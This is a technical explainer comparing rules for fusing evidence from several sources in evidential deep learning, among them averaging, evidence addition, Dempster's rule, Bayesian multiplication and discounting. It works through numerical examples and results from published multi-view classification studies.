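In a two-class example, two views each assign evidence 2 to the first class and 0 to the second, so each gives the first class a probability of 0.75. Averaging leaves that probability at 0.75. Evidence addition sums the evidence and adds the prior of 1 per class once, which gives 5/6. Dempster's rule adds a further 2 × 2/2 to the summed evidence for the first class, which gives 7/8. Multiplying the two views' probabilities for each class and rescaling gives 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9. This last rule doesn't require a Dirichlet distribution or produce one.

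The order is the same in a three-source example from *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018). The sources give class 1 probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with uncertainty masses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging gives a combined probability of 0.673, and averaging with more weight on confident sources gives 0.708. Addition gives 0.721 and Dempster's rule gives 0.777. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8, because the first source's odds of 2 to 3 cancel the second's odds of 3 to 2, leaving only the third source's probability.

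Averaging can also go wrong when sources are combined one at a time, because averaging two sources and then averaging the result with a third gives the third half of the total weight. Addition, Dempster's rule and multiplication don't have this problem. In the three-source example, the final probability is 0.718 if the most confident source comes last and 0.631 if it comes first, whereas the correct average is 0.673. *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning* describes applying a two-source average iteratively, which gives the last source too much weight unless the code tracks how many sources each average already contains.

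### Why weak sources never add up under addition

The rules differ much more when several sources weakly support the same answer. Suppose each source has evidence of 20 for class 1 and 10 for class 2. The table gives the probability of class 1 as the number of sources grows. The last row gives the correct value if the sources are independent and each one's observation is exactly twice as likely when class 1 is true.

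| Rule | 1 source | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Evidence addition | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 0.656 | 0.772 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| Multiplying the class probabilities | 0.656 | 0.785 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
| Independent 2-to-1 sources | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.970 | 0.999 |

Addition never gets past two thirds, however many sources there are. To see why, let E_i be the total evidence from source i. The combined probability is

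p_k = (1 + Σ_i e_k^i) / (K + Σ_i E_i)

Writing the 1 as K × (1/K) and each e_k^i as E_i × (e_k^i / E_i) turns this into

p_k = [ K × (1/K) + Σ_i E_i × (e_k^i / E_i) ] / (K + Σ_i E_i)

The combined probability is a weighted average of the prior probability 1/K, with weight K, and each source's evidence proportion e_k^i / E_i, with weight E_i, so it can't exceed the largest of these values. If every source puts two thirds of its evidence on class 1, the combined probability of class 1 approaches two thirds as more sources are added. The uncertainty mass keeps falling, so the Dirichlet distribution concentrates around a probability of about 0.667 for that class.

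That conclusion is right for a bag of balls. If five people each draw 30 balls, putting each ball back, and each gets 20 red ones, the group has seen 100 red balls in 150 draws. The next ball is red with probability 101/152, or 0.664. Adding evidence values treats them as counts like these.

Documents about one company are different because the company either complies or it doesn't. Imagine 1,000 compliant companies and 1,000 non-compliant ones. If 600 of the compliant companies and 300 of the others file on time, two thirds of the companies that file on time comply. Suppose strong internal controls occur in the same numbers as on-time filing in each group, and independently of it. Both signs then appear in 360 compliant companies and 90 non-compliant ones, so a company with both has a 0.8 probability of complying.

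One network estimates the share of compliant companies among those that file on time, and the other estimates it among those with strong controls. Adding their counts blends these two shares, but the question is about the share among companies with both signs. Neither network has estimated that share, and it lies outside the range of the other two.

Han and colleagues chose Dempster's rule partly because they considered combining several Dirichlet distributions intractable. Whether it is intractable depends on how they are combined. Multiplying their densities gives another Dirichlet distribution, with α_k = 1 + Σ_i e_k^i. This is equivalent to adding the evidence, so it is easy to compute but has the same limitation.

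The limit also applies to weighted averages, whether the weights are fixed or learned. The method by Wang and colleagues ends with a learned weighted average of evidence values, but it partly avoids the problem because one of those values comes from a network that takes all the sources as input and can learn the stronger conclusion directly.

### The rule for independent sources

Bayes' theorem gives the correct rule when the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the class is known, one source says nothing further about another. For sources x_1, …, x_n and class y,

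P(y | x_1, …, x_n) ∝ P(y) × Π_i P(x_i | y)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. A classifier supplies P(y | x_i) rather than P(x_i | y), but Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(x_i | y) = P(y | x_i) × P(x_i) / P(y)

The factor P(x_i) is the same for every class, so it disappears in the rescaling. Substituting the rest gives

P(y | x_1, …, x_n) ∝ P(y)^(1−n) × Π_i P(y | x_i)

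The rule multiplies the separate probabilities and divides by the prior n − 1 times. The division has no effect when all classes are equally likely beforehand, so five sources that each give odds of 2 to 1 together give odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 0.970. The networks in the table reach only 0.962 because the Dirichlet prior of 1 per class reduces each source's probability from 0.667 to 0.656, and these reductions compound.

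Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, tested this formula on pedestrian detection with a colour camera and a thermal camera. Their detectors were ordinary networks, so the test shows the effect of the rule without evidential training. The table shows miss rates (%) on the KAIST dataset, averaged over several levels of false alarms. Lower is better.

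| Method | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 14.6 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Thermal camera only | 24.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Averaging the scores | 21.5 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Keeping the higher score | 13.2 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Multiplying the probabilities | 9.9 | 5.4 | 8.5 |

Averaging the two cameras' scores did worse than using either camera alone. In an example from the paper, both cameras detect one person, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, and only the colour camera detects another, with 0.85. Averaging gives the first person 0.75, which ranks below the second even though both cameras detected the first. Multiplying the scores and normalising gives the first person 0.90, which ranks above the second.

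The gap between the rules was much smaller on FLIR, another dataset of road scenes. There, Chen and colleagues combined three detectors that shared some inputs, and multiplication scored 83.8 against 83.0 for averaging (higher is better). Multiplication also needs well-calibrated probabilities, because errors in them multiply too. Chen and colleagues found it crucial to calibrate the detectors before combining them, especially when mixing their own with other researchers' models.

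### What Dempster's rule multiplies

In the table of weak sources, Dempster's rule comes close to multiplication because it multiplies the two sources' plausibilities for each class and then rescales them, as *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) explains. The plausibility of a class is its belief plus the uncommitted mass, b_k + u, which is all the mass that doesn't count against the class.

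In an evidential network, b_k + u equals (e_k + K)/S, while the class probability is (e_k + 1)/S. Dempster's rule therefore multiplies the values of e_k + K across sources, and the Bayesian rule with equal priors multiplies the values of e_k + 1. For two classes with evidence of 20 and 10, the ratio per source is 22 to 12 under Dempster's rule and 21 to 11 under the Bayesian rule. Combining five such sources raises these ratios to the fifth power, which accounts for the 0.954 and 0.962.

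With two classes the difference is small. But if there are 100 classes and two sources each have evidence of 10 for the same class and 0 for the rest, each source alone gives that class a probability of 0.10. Addition raises it to 0.175 and Dempster's rule to 0.182, because Dempster's rule adds only 10 × 10/100 = 1 extra unit of evidence. Multiplying the probabilities and normalizing gives 0.55. The strength of Dempster's rule therefore depends on the number of classes, and with many classes it can be almost as weak as addition.

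This comes from how evidential deep learning converts evidence values into beliefs, and Dempster's rule doesn't require it. Following Denœux, a source that is twice as likely under class 1 as under class 2 can have a belief of 0.5 in class 1 and leave 0.5 uncommitted, which gives plausibilities of 1 and 0.5. Combining five such sources gives plausibilities of 1 and 1/32, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.970 for class 1. Denœux shows that an ordinary softmax layer can also be understood as Dempster's rule applied to the contributions of its input features.

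Dempster's rule also greatly inflates the strength S. Five sources, each with evidence values of 20 and 10, have a total of 150. The bonuses turn this into about 337,650, so the uncertainty mass u falls to 0.000006, compared with 0.013 under addition. A probability of 0.954 is reasonable for five independent sources, but evidence equivalent to more than 300,000 observations is not. If a developer used u to decide which cases a person should check, almost any file with enough documents would pass without review.

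### What training can compensate for

Han and colleagues also train their networks on the combined output, so the networks can adapt their evidence values to the rule, which could partly make up for the limit of addition. Suppose five independent sources each favour one of two classes with odds of 2 to 1, and each network outputs evidence of 6.2 for its source's favoured class and 0 for the other. When all five agree, addition gives the correct probability of 0.970 for that class.

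| Sources for and against class 1 | Evidence addition | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.782 | 0.889 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.594 | 0.667 |

However, each network on its own now gives its class a probability of 0.878, when the correct figure is 0.667. The loss on the separate sources would lower that probability, so under addition it conflicts with the loss on the combined output. The two losses are compatible under the Bayesian rule when the sources are independent, because correct separate probabilities then produce the correct combined one. The weighted-average limit is therefore a property of the addition rule, but how much it harms accuracy depends on which outputs the developer trains.

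### Which rule fits which sources

Addition is right when the sources are separate samples from one process and the unknown is a proportion, as when several people draw from the same bag. Multiplication is right when there is one fixed answer and the sources are independent given that answer. Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, and for evidential networks it approximates multiplication when the number of classes K is small or the evidence values are large compared with K.

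Averaging suits dependent sources, such as two observers who have assessed the same evidence but may have interpreted it differently (*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, 2007). Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend confidence-weighted averaging when dependent sources are very certain in a few specific situations and uncertain otherwise.

None of the rules completely fits the company's file. The question has one fixed answer, so addition is incorrect. But a punctual filing and strong internal controls are probably related even among compliant companies, so multiplication would overstate the case. The right probability could lie somewhere between the figure for one document and the figure for five independent ones, and the separate outputs don't show where.

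### Counting the prior once

Adding evidence is also easy to code incorrectly. Software usually stores the Dirichlet parameters α_k, which already include the prior of 1, so adding the parameters of n sources counts the prior n times. For example, if five sources each have evidence values of 2 and 0, each has parameters (3, 1). Adding these parameters gives (15, 5) and a probability of 0.75 for class 1, the same as one source alone. The correct parameters are (11, 1), which give a probability of 0.917.

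The repair is to add the evidence values first and the prior afterwards, or to subtract the surplus:

α_k = Σ_i α_k^i − (n − 1)

Van der Heijden and colleagues avoid the error by storing the evidence, the base rates and the prior weight as separate quantities.

The error makes the probabilities too close to uniform and the uncertainty mass u too low. In the example, u is 2/20, or 0.10, when it should be 2/12, or 0.17. The problem is clearest with blank pages. Five of them, with parameters of (1, 1) each, sum to (5, 5), which gives an uncertainty mass of 0.2, as if the pages contained a good deal of balanced evidence. With 100 blank pages it would be 0.01. The correct value is 1 in both cases.

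A developer can therefore test a combination rule by adding a blank source, which should change nothing. Adding the evidence, Dempster's rule and multiplication with equal priors all pass. If the photograph with evidence values of 8, 1 and 0 gets a blank caption, these rules leave the probability of "cat" at 0.75. Summing the Dirichlet parameters fails, lowering the probability to 0.67 and u from 0.25 to 0.20. Plain averaging also fails because it halves the evidence, but at least it raises u, to 0.40.

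A similar error can occur with ordinary classifiers, because each output P(y | x_i) already includes the class frequencies. In their 2021 detection study, Chen and colleagues point out that adding logits without dividing by the prior can count the prior too many times, and that the effect grows with the number of sources. Suppose 60% of companies comply and five documents contain no information about compliance. Each classifier should output 0.6, but multiplying the five outputs and rescaling gives 0.88, which is too confident. Dividing the product by the prior four times before rescaling gives 0.6. In the study's experiments, the division helped only slightly, and equal priors worked well even when some classes were much more common.

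## Sources that contradict each other

The company's file contains documents that contradict each other. Suppose one document produces evidence values of 20 for "compliant" and 0 for "not compliant", and another produces 0 and 20. The reduced Dempster's rule adds a bonus only for classes that both sources support. Neither class has support from both documents, so the combined evidence is 20 for each class.

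| | Belief in "compliant" | Belief in "not compliant" | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.909 | 0 | 0.091 |
| The other document | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Combined | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |

The combined probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are reasonable, but the uncertainty mass u has nearly halved, as if the contradiction had made the file more informative. If a developer sends an auditor only the files with a high u, this one will pass without review.

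### Why contradiction can't raise the uncertainty mass

The same thing happens with any two sources. The rule adds their evidence values and a bonus that can't be negative, so the combined total is at least as large as either source's total. Since u falls as the total grows, the combined u can't exceed the smaller of the two original values. Evidence addition has the same property because it is the same rule without the bonus. Training can't change this, since the proof holds for any evidence values the networks output.

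Han and colleagues, who prove this limit, also write that u increases when the sources conflict. Both statements can be true because conflict leaves more uncertainty than agreement would, but less than either document has alone. The rule sets u = u1 × u2 / (1 − C), where C is the contradictory part, so u grows with C if u1 and u2 stay fixed. Two documents that each have evidence of 20 for the same class give a combined u of 0.008, compared with 0.048 for the contradictory pair.

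### No evidence and balanced evidence

A low uncertainty u with equal class probabilities means the evidence is plentiful but balanced. Han and colleagues rely on the penalty on evidence for wrong classes to discourage such outputs. Combining contradictory sources can still produce them at prediction time, even if each source's network supports only one class.

An auditor with no evidence would ask for more documents. If the documents on file supported opposite conclusions equally well, it would make more sense to check whether one of them was wrong, out of date or about another company.

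The combined output may not even show that the documents disagree. If two documents are each mixed, with evidence of 10 for both classes, addition gives 20 and 20, exactly as it does for the contradictory pair. To detect conflict, a system has to compare the separate outputs before combining them. Subjective logic has a measure for this, the degree of conflict:

DC = ½ Σ_k |p1_k − p2_k| × (1 − u1) × (1 − u2)

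The conflict measure is high only when the sources give different probabilities and both have low uncertainty. It is 0.75 for the contradictory pair and 0 for the two mixed documents.

### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is a case that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1979. In a medical version, one doctor assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Neither leaves any belief uncommitted, so they agree only on the tumour, and the product of their beliefs in it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and rescales this product to 1, so the combined diagnosis is a brain tumour with complete certainty.

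*Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules on this example. Evidence addition and averaging both give a belief of 0.495 to each doctor's preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to the tumour. These beliefs are more plausible, but u is still 0.

An evidential network can't reproduce the example exactly, because u = 0 would require infinite evidence. If each source gives evidence values of 99 and 1, the combined values are 99 for each of the other two diagnoses and about 2.3 for the tumour, which gives the tumour a probability of only 0.016. At the same 99:1 ratio, the tumour becomes the most probable diagnosis only when each source's total evidence exceeds about 29,100. Reaching that total takes a raw score of nearly 29,000 with ReLU or softplus, but only about 10.3 with the exponential activation.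 Zadeh's result is therefore a risk mainly for networks that produce very large evidence values, and whether they do depends on the activation and the training.

### The case for Dempster's rule

The strange diagnosis follows from what the doctors reported. A doctor who gives a diagnosis a belief of 0 and leaves no belief uncommitted has ruled it out. If one doctor rightly rules out concussion and the other rightly rules out meningitis, only the tumour remains. Multiplying the probabilities by the Bayesian rule gives the same answer.

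On this view, Dempster's rule is for reliable sources, and unreliable ones need an adjustment before it is applied. Glenn Shafer's 1976 book on the theory includes such a step, called discounting. For a source with reliability η between 0 and 1, it moves part of the belief into the uncertainty mass:

b′_k = η × b_k and u′ = 1 − η + η × u

If both doctors have a reliability of 0.9, the combined belief in the tumour falls from 1 to 0.01, and each of the other diagnoses gets 0.47.

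Discounting can also resolve the contradiction in the company's file if the file's credibility scores measure reliability. Suppose the tax filing, with a score of 0.95, supports "compliant" and the industry report, with a score of 0.42, counts against it. Discounting reduces their evidence values from 20 each to 12.7 and 1.2. Dempster's rule then gives "compliant" a probability of 0.86, with u at 0.13.

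η is hard to set when a file has no credibility scores. An evidential network's own u doesn't help when the unreliable source is easy to classify. If someone files a sharp photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat, the photograph will produce strong evidence for "dog" and a low u, so only the disagreement with the caption suggests that something is wrong.

### Averaging contradictory sources

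In *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, Xu, Si and colleagues (2024) object to rules that reduce uncertainty with every extra source. In their example, two people name the colours of balls from a box, and one of them can't tell red from green. When a red ball comes out, one may say "red" and the other "green". If nobody knows which person is colour-blind, hearing both answers shouldn't increase confidence.

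Xu and colleagues' method averages the evidence values. The contradictory documents then combine to evidence of 10 and 10, and u stays at 0.091. This avoids the false gain in certainty, but u would also be 0.091 if both documents supported "compliant", because agreement does not reduce u under averaging. Xu and colleagues write that their method raises u for contradictory sources, but their proof compares only the uncertainty masses. A new source raises u if it is more uncertain than the existing opinion and lowers u if it is less uncertain, regardless of which classes the two support.

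Xu and colleagues trained on consistent examples and altered only the test data. They added random noise to some examples and changed one source in others so that it belonged to the wrong class. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after these changes.

| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Evidence addition | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 98.5 → 92.8 | 99.3 → 93.1 | 99.4 → 94.4 |
| CUB | 90.6 → 73.4 | 95.4 → 74.4 | 98.5 → 76.5 |
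| HMDB | 65.2 → 47.2 | 88.2 → 67.6 | 90.8 → 70.8 |
| Scene15 | 67.7 → 42.3 | 75.6 → 48.4 | 76.2 → 57.0 |
| Caltech101 | 92.8 → 90.2 | 94.6 → 90.6 | 95.4 → 92.4 |
| PIE | 91.9 → 61.7 | 92.3 → 68.2 | 94.7 → 84.0 |

The averaging method has the highest accuracy throughout, but much of its lead existed before conflict was introduced. It also trains with an extra loss that penalises conflict between sources, so the table doesn't show how much the combination rule contributes on its own. On CUB, HMDB and Caltech101, its accuracy fell more than the Dempster method's. Its clearest advantage under conflict is on PIE and Scene15.

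Xu and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate, u, only by adding noise to half of the CUB test examples. They found that u rose as the noise grew stronger. But noise can raise u by reducing the evidence from the noisy source, so this result doesn't show what happens when two clear sources contradict each other.

### Does the order of the sources matter?

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Trusted Unified Feature-Neighborhood Dynamics for Multi-View Classification*, claim that methods based on Dempster's rule depend on the order in which they combine the sources. The rule itself doesn't. Its formula for evidence values can be rewritten as

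1 + e_k/K = (1 + e1_k/K) × (1 + e2_k/K)

and a product is the same in any order.

The experiment behind the claim used the six descriptions of each handwritten digit, with the descriptions numbered 0 to 5. Huang and colleagues added noise to different descriptions and measured accuracy. Some of the results, in percent, are below.

| Noisy descriptions | Averaging | Evidence addition | Huang and colleagues |
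|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 94.8 |
| 2 and 5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 95.0 |
| 0, 2 and 4 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 94.5 |

The experiment changed which descriptions were noisy, not the order in which they were combined. It compared the averaging method by Xu and colleagues with TMDL-OA, which Bezirganyan and colleagues classify as evidence addition. Neither method uses Dempster's rule. The mix-up seems to come from the appendix, where Huang and colleagues say that the code implements Dempster's rule, although it averages the sources one after another.

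Averaging in sequence favors the last source, although they write that the first has too much influence. With six sources, the first two each get a weight of 1/32 and the last gets 1/2. These weights may help explain why noise in description 0 harmed the averaging method so little. But they can't explain why evidence addition, which has no such weights, also lost so much accuracy when description 4 was noisy. The descriptions probably differ in how useful they are or in how noise affects them. A direct test would keep the same descriptions noisy and change only the order.

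Huang and colleagues also compared different combination rules within their own network, which is a more informative test of Dempster's rule. On contradictory test data, Dempster's rule scored lower than averaging on the handwritten digits (91.8% vs. 96.0%) but higher on Scene15 (66.7% vs. 65.3%).

### Discounting by disagreement

Bezirganyan and colleagues use disagreement to estimate reliability. Their method calculates the degree of conflict (DC) for every pair of sources. It then sets each source's η to the product of 1 − DC over all the other sources. Finally, it discounts each source's beliefs by its η and averages the results. For the two contradictory documents, η is 0.25. The combined belief is 0.11 in each class, and u rises from 0.091 to 0.77. Dempster's rule would give a u of 0.63 after the same discounting, so the discounting accounts for most of the increase.

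To test this, they replaced one source in each test example with one from a different class, then used AUROC to measure how well u separated the altered examples from unaltered ones.

| Rule | CUB | Caltech101 | Handwritten | PIE | Scene15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Evidence addition | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Averaging in sequence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
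| Averaging all at once | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Discounting, then averaging | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Addition and averaging are close to chance on most datasets, as their formulas suggest. Under both rules, u depends only on how much evidence each source has, so replacing a clear photograph with an equally clear one of something else does not change u. Dempster's rule does better on Caltech101 and the handwritten digits, probably because contradictory sources do not get the bonus for agreement. This fits Han and colleagues' statement if they meant that u is higher under conflict than under agreement.

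Discounting works only when the separate networks are confident. On Scene15 the networks were uncertain even about unaltered images, and on CUB the network for one of the two sources was uncertain, so the degree of conflict stayed low. The activation function also matters, because small evidence values mean low confidence. Bezirganyan and colleagues used the exponential with discounting because softplus gave small evidence values. With softplus, the score on PIE fell from 0.71 to 0.34, no better than the other rules.

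The choice of rule had little effect on accuracy. On the altered examples, every rule scored between 49% and 54% on CUB and between 60% and 62% on Caltech101, where each example has two sources. If two clear sources disagree, their outputs don't show which one is wrong. With six descriptions per digit, the unaltered ones can outweigh the replacement, and both Dempster's rule and discounting reached about 97%.

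Averaging in sequence was the exception, scoring 90.2% on the altered digits, compared with 95.7% for averaging all six descriptions at once. On PIE, averaging in sequence scored 84.4%, averaging all at once scored 91.7%, and Dempster's rule scored 91.4%. Xu and colleagues had found that averaging did much better than Dempster's rule on PIE, so the choice of rule alone doesn't seem to explain their result. However, the two studies created conflict differently, and their scores aren't directly comparable.

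When all sources give the same output, the degree of conflict is 0 and nothing is discounted. The method then behaves like plain averaging, with no gain from agreement. Small differences can still add up. If ten sources each have a degree of conflict of 0.1 with all the others, η is 0.9 to the ninth power, or 0.39. Bezirganyan and colleagues therefore allow a gentler version, which replaces 1 − DC with

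(1 − DC^λ)^(1/λ)

With λ = 3, the same ten sources keep almost all their belief (η = 0.997). The results in the table use λ = 1, the strict version.

A single dissenting source can also sharply reduce confidence in the combined result. Suppose four documents each have evidence of 20 for "compliant" and a fifth has 20 against. The dissenting document loses almost all its belief, but each agreeing document also loses three quarters of its belief, however many agree. The final probability of "compliant" is 0.59 with u at 0.81, compared with 0.77 and 0.09 under plain averaging. That much caution may suit a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, but one bad document would be enough to send a well-supported file for review.

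### Sources altered by an attacker

An attacker can make a source both wrong and convincing. In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) altered one randomly chosen source in each test example using projected gradient descent, which makes a series of small changes that increase the network's loss. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the attack.

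| Dataset | Dempster's rule | Dempster's rule with joined source | Averaging | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 91.9 → 17.8 | 93.8 → 40.3 | 93.7 → 41.6 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| Scene | 67.7 → 18.2 | 71.6 → 13.5 | 73.2 → 6.7 | 74.4 → 48.7 |
| Leaves | 86.8 → 21.0 | 98.4 → 73.4 | 94.6 → 54.4 | 97.9 → 87.3 |
| Fashion | 95.4 → 31.3 | 96.2 → 74.9 | 95.2 → 18.3 | 99.0 → 91.2 |

On PIE, the attack substantially lowered the averaging method's uncertainty, even though it cut accuracy by more than half. A small example shows how this can happen. Two sources with evidence of 20 and 5 for the correct class have an average of 12.5 and a u of 0.14. If an attack turns the weaker source's output into 60 for the wrong class, the averages become 10 for the correct class and 30 for the wrong one. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.74, and u falls to 0.05.

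Averaging was more robust than Dempster's rule on PIE and Leaves but less robust on Scene and Fashion. The method by Wang and colleagues held up best, and it still combines its sources with Dempster's rule. It first uses a network trained on both clean and attacked examples to separate the reliable features from the altered ones, and it repairs some of the altered ones. This supports the view that unreliable sources need treatment before the rule is applied, though the method had the advantage of training on the same kind of attack.

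Training on attacked examples was not enough by itself. It raised the averaging method's accuracy on Fashion from 18.3% to 90.7%, but lowered it on PIE from 41.6% to 7.5%.

### Learned weights

A network can also learn how much weight to give each source. Huang and colleagues compare the sources' evidence values and ignore connections between sources that are too dissimilar. In one demonstration, one of six descriptions of a digit was mismatched, and its connections to the other five dropped to zero. On contradictory Scene15 data, their method reached 67.2% accuracy, against 57.0% for Xu and colleagues' method. On a dataset of animal photographs, though, accuracy was higher with contradictory sources (90.9%) than with normal ones (89.5%), which is hard to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest the method's sensitivity to its settings may be responsible.

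Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, train a separate network, called a router, that uses all the sources together to set their weights for each example. The final output is a weighted average of the evidence values, including those from a network that receives all the sources at once. They tested it on ordinary data rather than on deliberately contradictory sources, so their results show how the different methods perform when sources mostly agree. The ECE figures below use 1 − u as the confidence.

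| Dataset | Dempster's rule: accuracy / ECE (%) | Averaging: accuracy / ECE (%) | Router: accuracy / ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 98.0 / 13.3 | 98.0 / 64.9 | 99.1 / 5.4 |
| Scene15 | 75.8 / 46.1 | 76.0 / 58.6 | 82.9 / 6.9 |
| PIE | 91.3 / 74.5 | 95.3 / 87.1 | 97.9 / 52.5 |
| Caltech101, six descriptions | 93.7 / 6.4 | 94.6 / 47.1 | 96.7 / 7.6 |

Averaging classified 98% of the handwritten digits correctly, so its ECE of 64.9% must come from underconfidence, with u at about 0.67 on average. Averaging had a higher ECE than Dempster's rule on all eight datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested for calibration. Ignoring agreement would be expected to cause this problem, but the two methods also use different training losses.

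The router largely avoids this drawback, but it may not give the most weight to the source that is right in a particular dispute. On four datasets, the average correlation between a network's overall accuracy and its average weight was 0.78, but the correlation between its weight on a single example and whether its prediction for that example was correct was only 0.18. The weights mostly reflected which sources are good in general, which helps little when a normally reliable document is in the wrong file.

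Adding contradictory examples to the training data might help, but these methods usually train each source's network on the label of the whole example, so a photograph of a dog misfiled under "cat" would train its network to classify dogs as cats. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) accounts for conflict when it combines the sources and limits the effect of such misleading labels during training.

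## Sources that repeat one another or use different scales

Suppose the company's file contains the record of strong internal controls five times, and each copy gives evidence values of 2 for "compliant" and 0 for "not compliant". The extra copies add no new information, so the output should be the same as for one copy, with an uncertainty mass u of 0.5 and a probability of 0.75 for "compliant".

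| Rule | u with five copies | Probability of "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Evidence addition | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 0.031 | 0.984 |
| Multiplying the class probabilities | none | 0.996 |

The combination rules that benefit most when independent sources agree also make the largest errors when the sources are copies. Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but most overlap is partial. Two newspaper articles may rely on the same agency report, and in many benchmark datasets the sources are different numerical descriptions of one photograph.

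### What averaging does with copies

Averaging suits sources that share their observations, like the two sensors in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* that observe one process at the same time, but it adds no confidence when separate sources agree. Repetition also skews the average unless every source appears equally often. Suppose the controls record has evidence of 20 for "compliant" and a report of old violations has evidence of 30 against it. With one copy of each, the averages are 10 and 15, and "compliant" has a probability of 0.41. With four copies of the controls record, the averages are 16 and 6, and the probability rises to 0.71.

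In their work on correlated sources, Wang and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data with three classes. Source A identified class 1, source C helped identify class 2, and source B was highly correlated with A. They started with A and C, then added two copies of B. With averaging, confidence on class 1 rose by 5.6 points although accuracy fell by 0.4. On class 2, confidence fell by 11.2 points and accuracy by 4.3.

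They also added up to four copied sources to four real datasets. With four copies, their own method lost 3.4 points of accuracy on average, while the averaging method by Xu and colleagues lost 33.0. The way the code averages may explain part of the larger loss. If it averages in sequence and four copies of one source come last, those copies get 15/16 of the total weight, however many other sources there are.

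### Estimating the overlap

A rule for dependent sources should be idempotent, meaning that combining an output with a copy of itself returns the same output. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) discusses two candidates, averaging and Denœux's cautious rule. When all sources support the same single class and no other, Dempster's rule multiplies their uncertainty masses, so five copies of an output with u = 0.5 give 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.031. The cautious rule takes the minimum instead, as a table in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) shows, so u stays at 0.5.

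Under the cautious rule, a weak source doesn't dilute a strong one. If two agreeing sources have uncertainty masses of 0.5 and 0.25, the rule returns 0.25, whereas averaging their evidence returns 0.33. But the rule treats the weaker source's evidence as already included in the stronger one's, so five independent documents of equal strength count as one.

Chebbah, Martin and Ben Yaghlane (2015), in *Combining partially independent belief functions*, tried to measure independence, which they describe as "always assumed but never verified". Their method needs many cases that both sources have judged. It sorts each source's outputs into clusters, one per class, and matches the clusters of the two sources. The more cases the matched clusters share, the lower the degree of independence γ, which runs from 0 to 1. The combined output is then

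γ × (conjunctive rule) + (1 − γ) × (cautious rule)

where the conjunctive rule is Dempster's rule without the final rescaling. In 100 tests with randomly generated independent sources, the average γ was 0.68, well short of 1.

More seriously, accurate sources look dependent. Two doctors who work separately and are nearly always right will sort their patients into nearly the same groups, so γ will be low. The Bayesian rule requires independence given the true class, so it would be better to test whether the doctors make the same mistakes. With more than two sources, Chebbah and colleagues use the highest γ of any pair. A file with five copies of one document and one unrelated document would count as mostly independent, and the copies would reinforce one another.

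Wang and colleagues estimate overlap separately for each example, from the difference between two sources' evidence values:

c_ij = Σ_k |e_k^i − e_k^j|

Each pair's share of the total difference determines how much of one source's belief reaches the other, and the rest of that belief moves into the uncertainty mass. The method then combines the corrected evidence values in a learned weighted average. Without the correction, accuracy on a dataset of leaves from 100 species fell from 99.8% to 90.6%, but accuracy on handwritten digits didn't change.

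This formula can't distinguish repetition from independent agreement, because two independent documents with the same evidence values have a difference of zero, just like copies. It also treats a misfiled document that contradicts all the others as highly complementary. Huang and colleagues instead give more weight to similar sources, which reduces the influence of misfiled documents but lets copies increase one another's weight.

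### An ambivalent source can outvote a clear one

Both the difference c_ij and the result of evidence addition depend on the scale of the evidence values. Suppose an audit gives 60 for "compliant" and 40 for "not compliant", while a letter from the tax office gives 0 and 10. Dividing the audit's values by ten leaves its proportions unchanged but can change the combined answer.

| Rule | Probability of "compliant", audit at 60 and 40 | Audit at 6 and 4 |
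|---|---|---|
| Evidence addition | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Averaging | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Multiplying the class probabilities | 0.12 | 0.11 |

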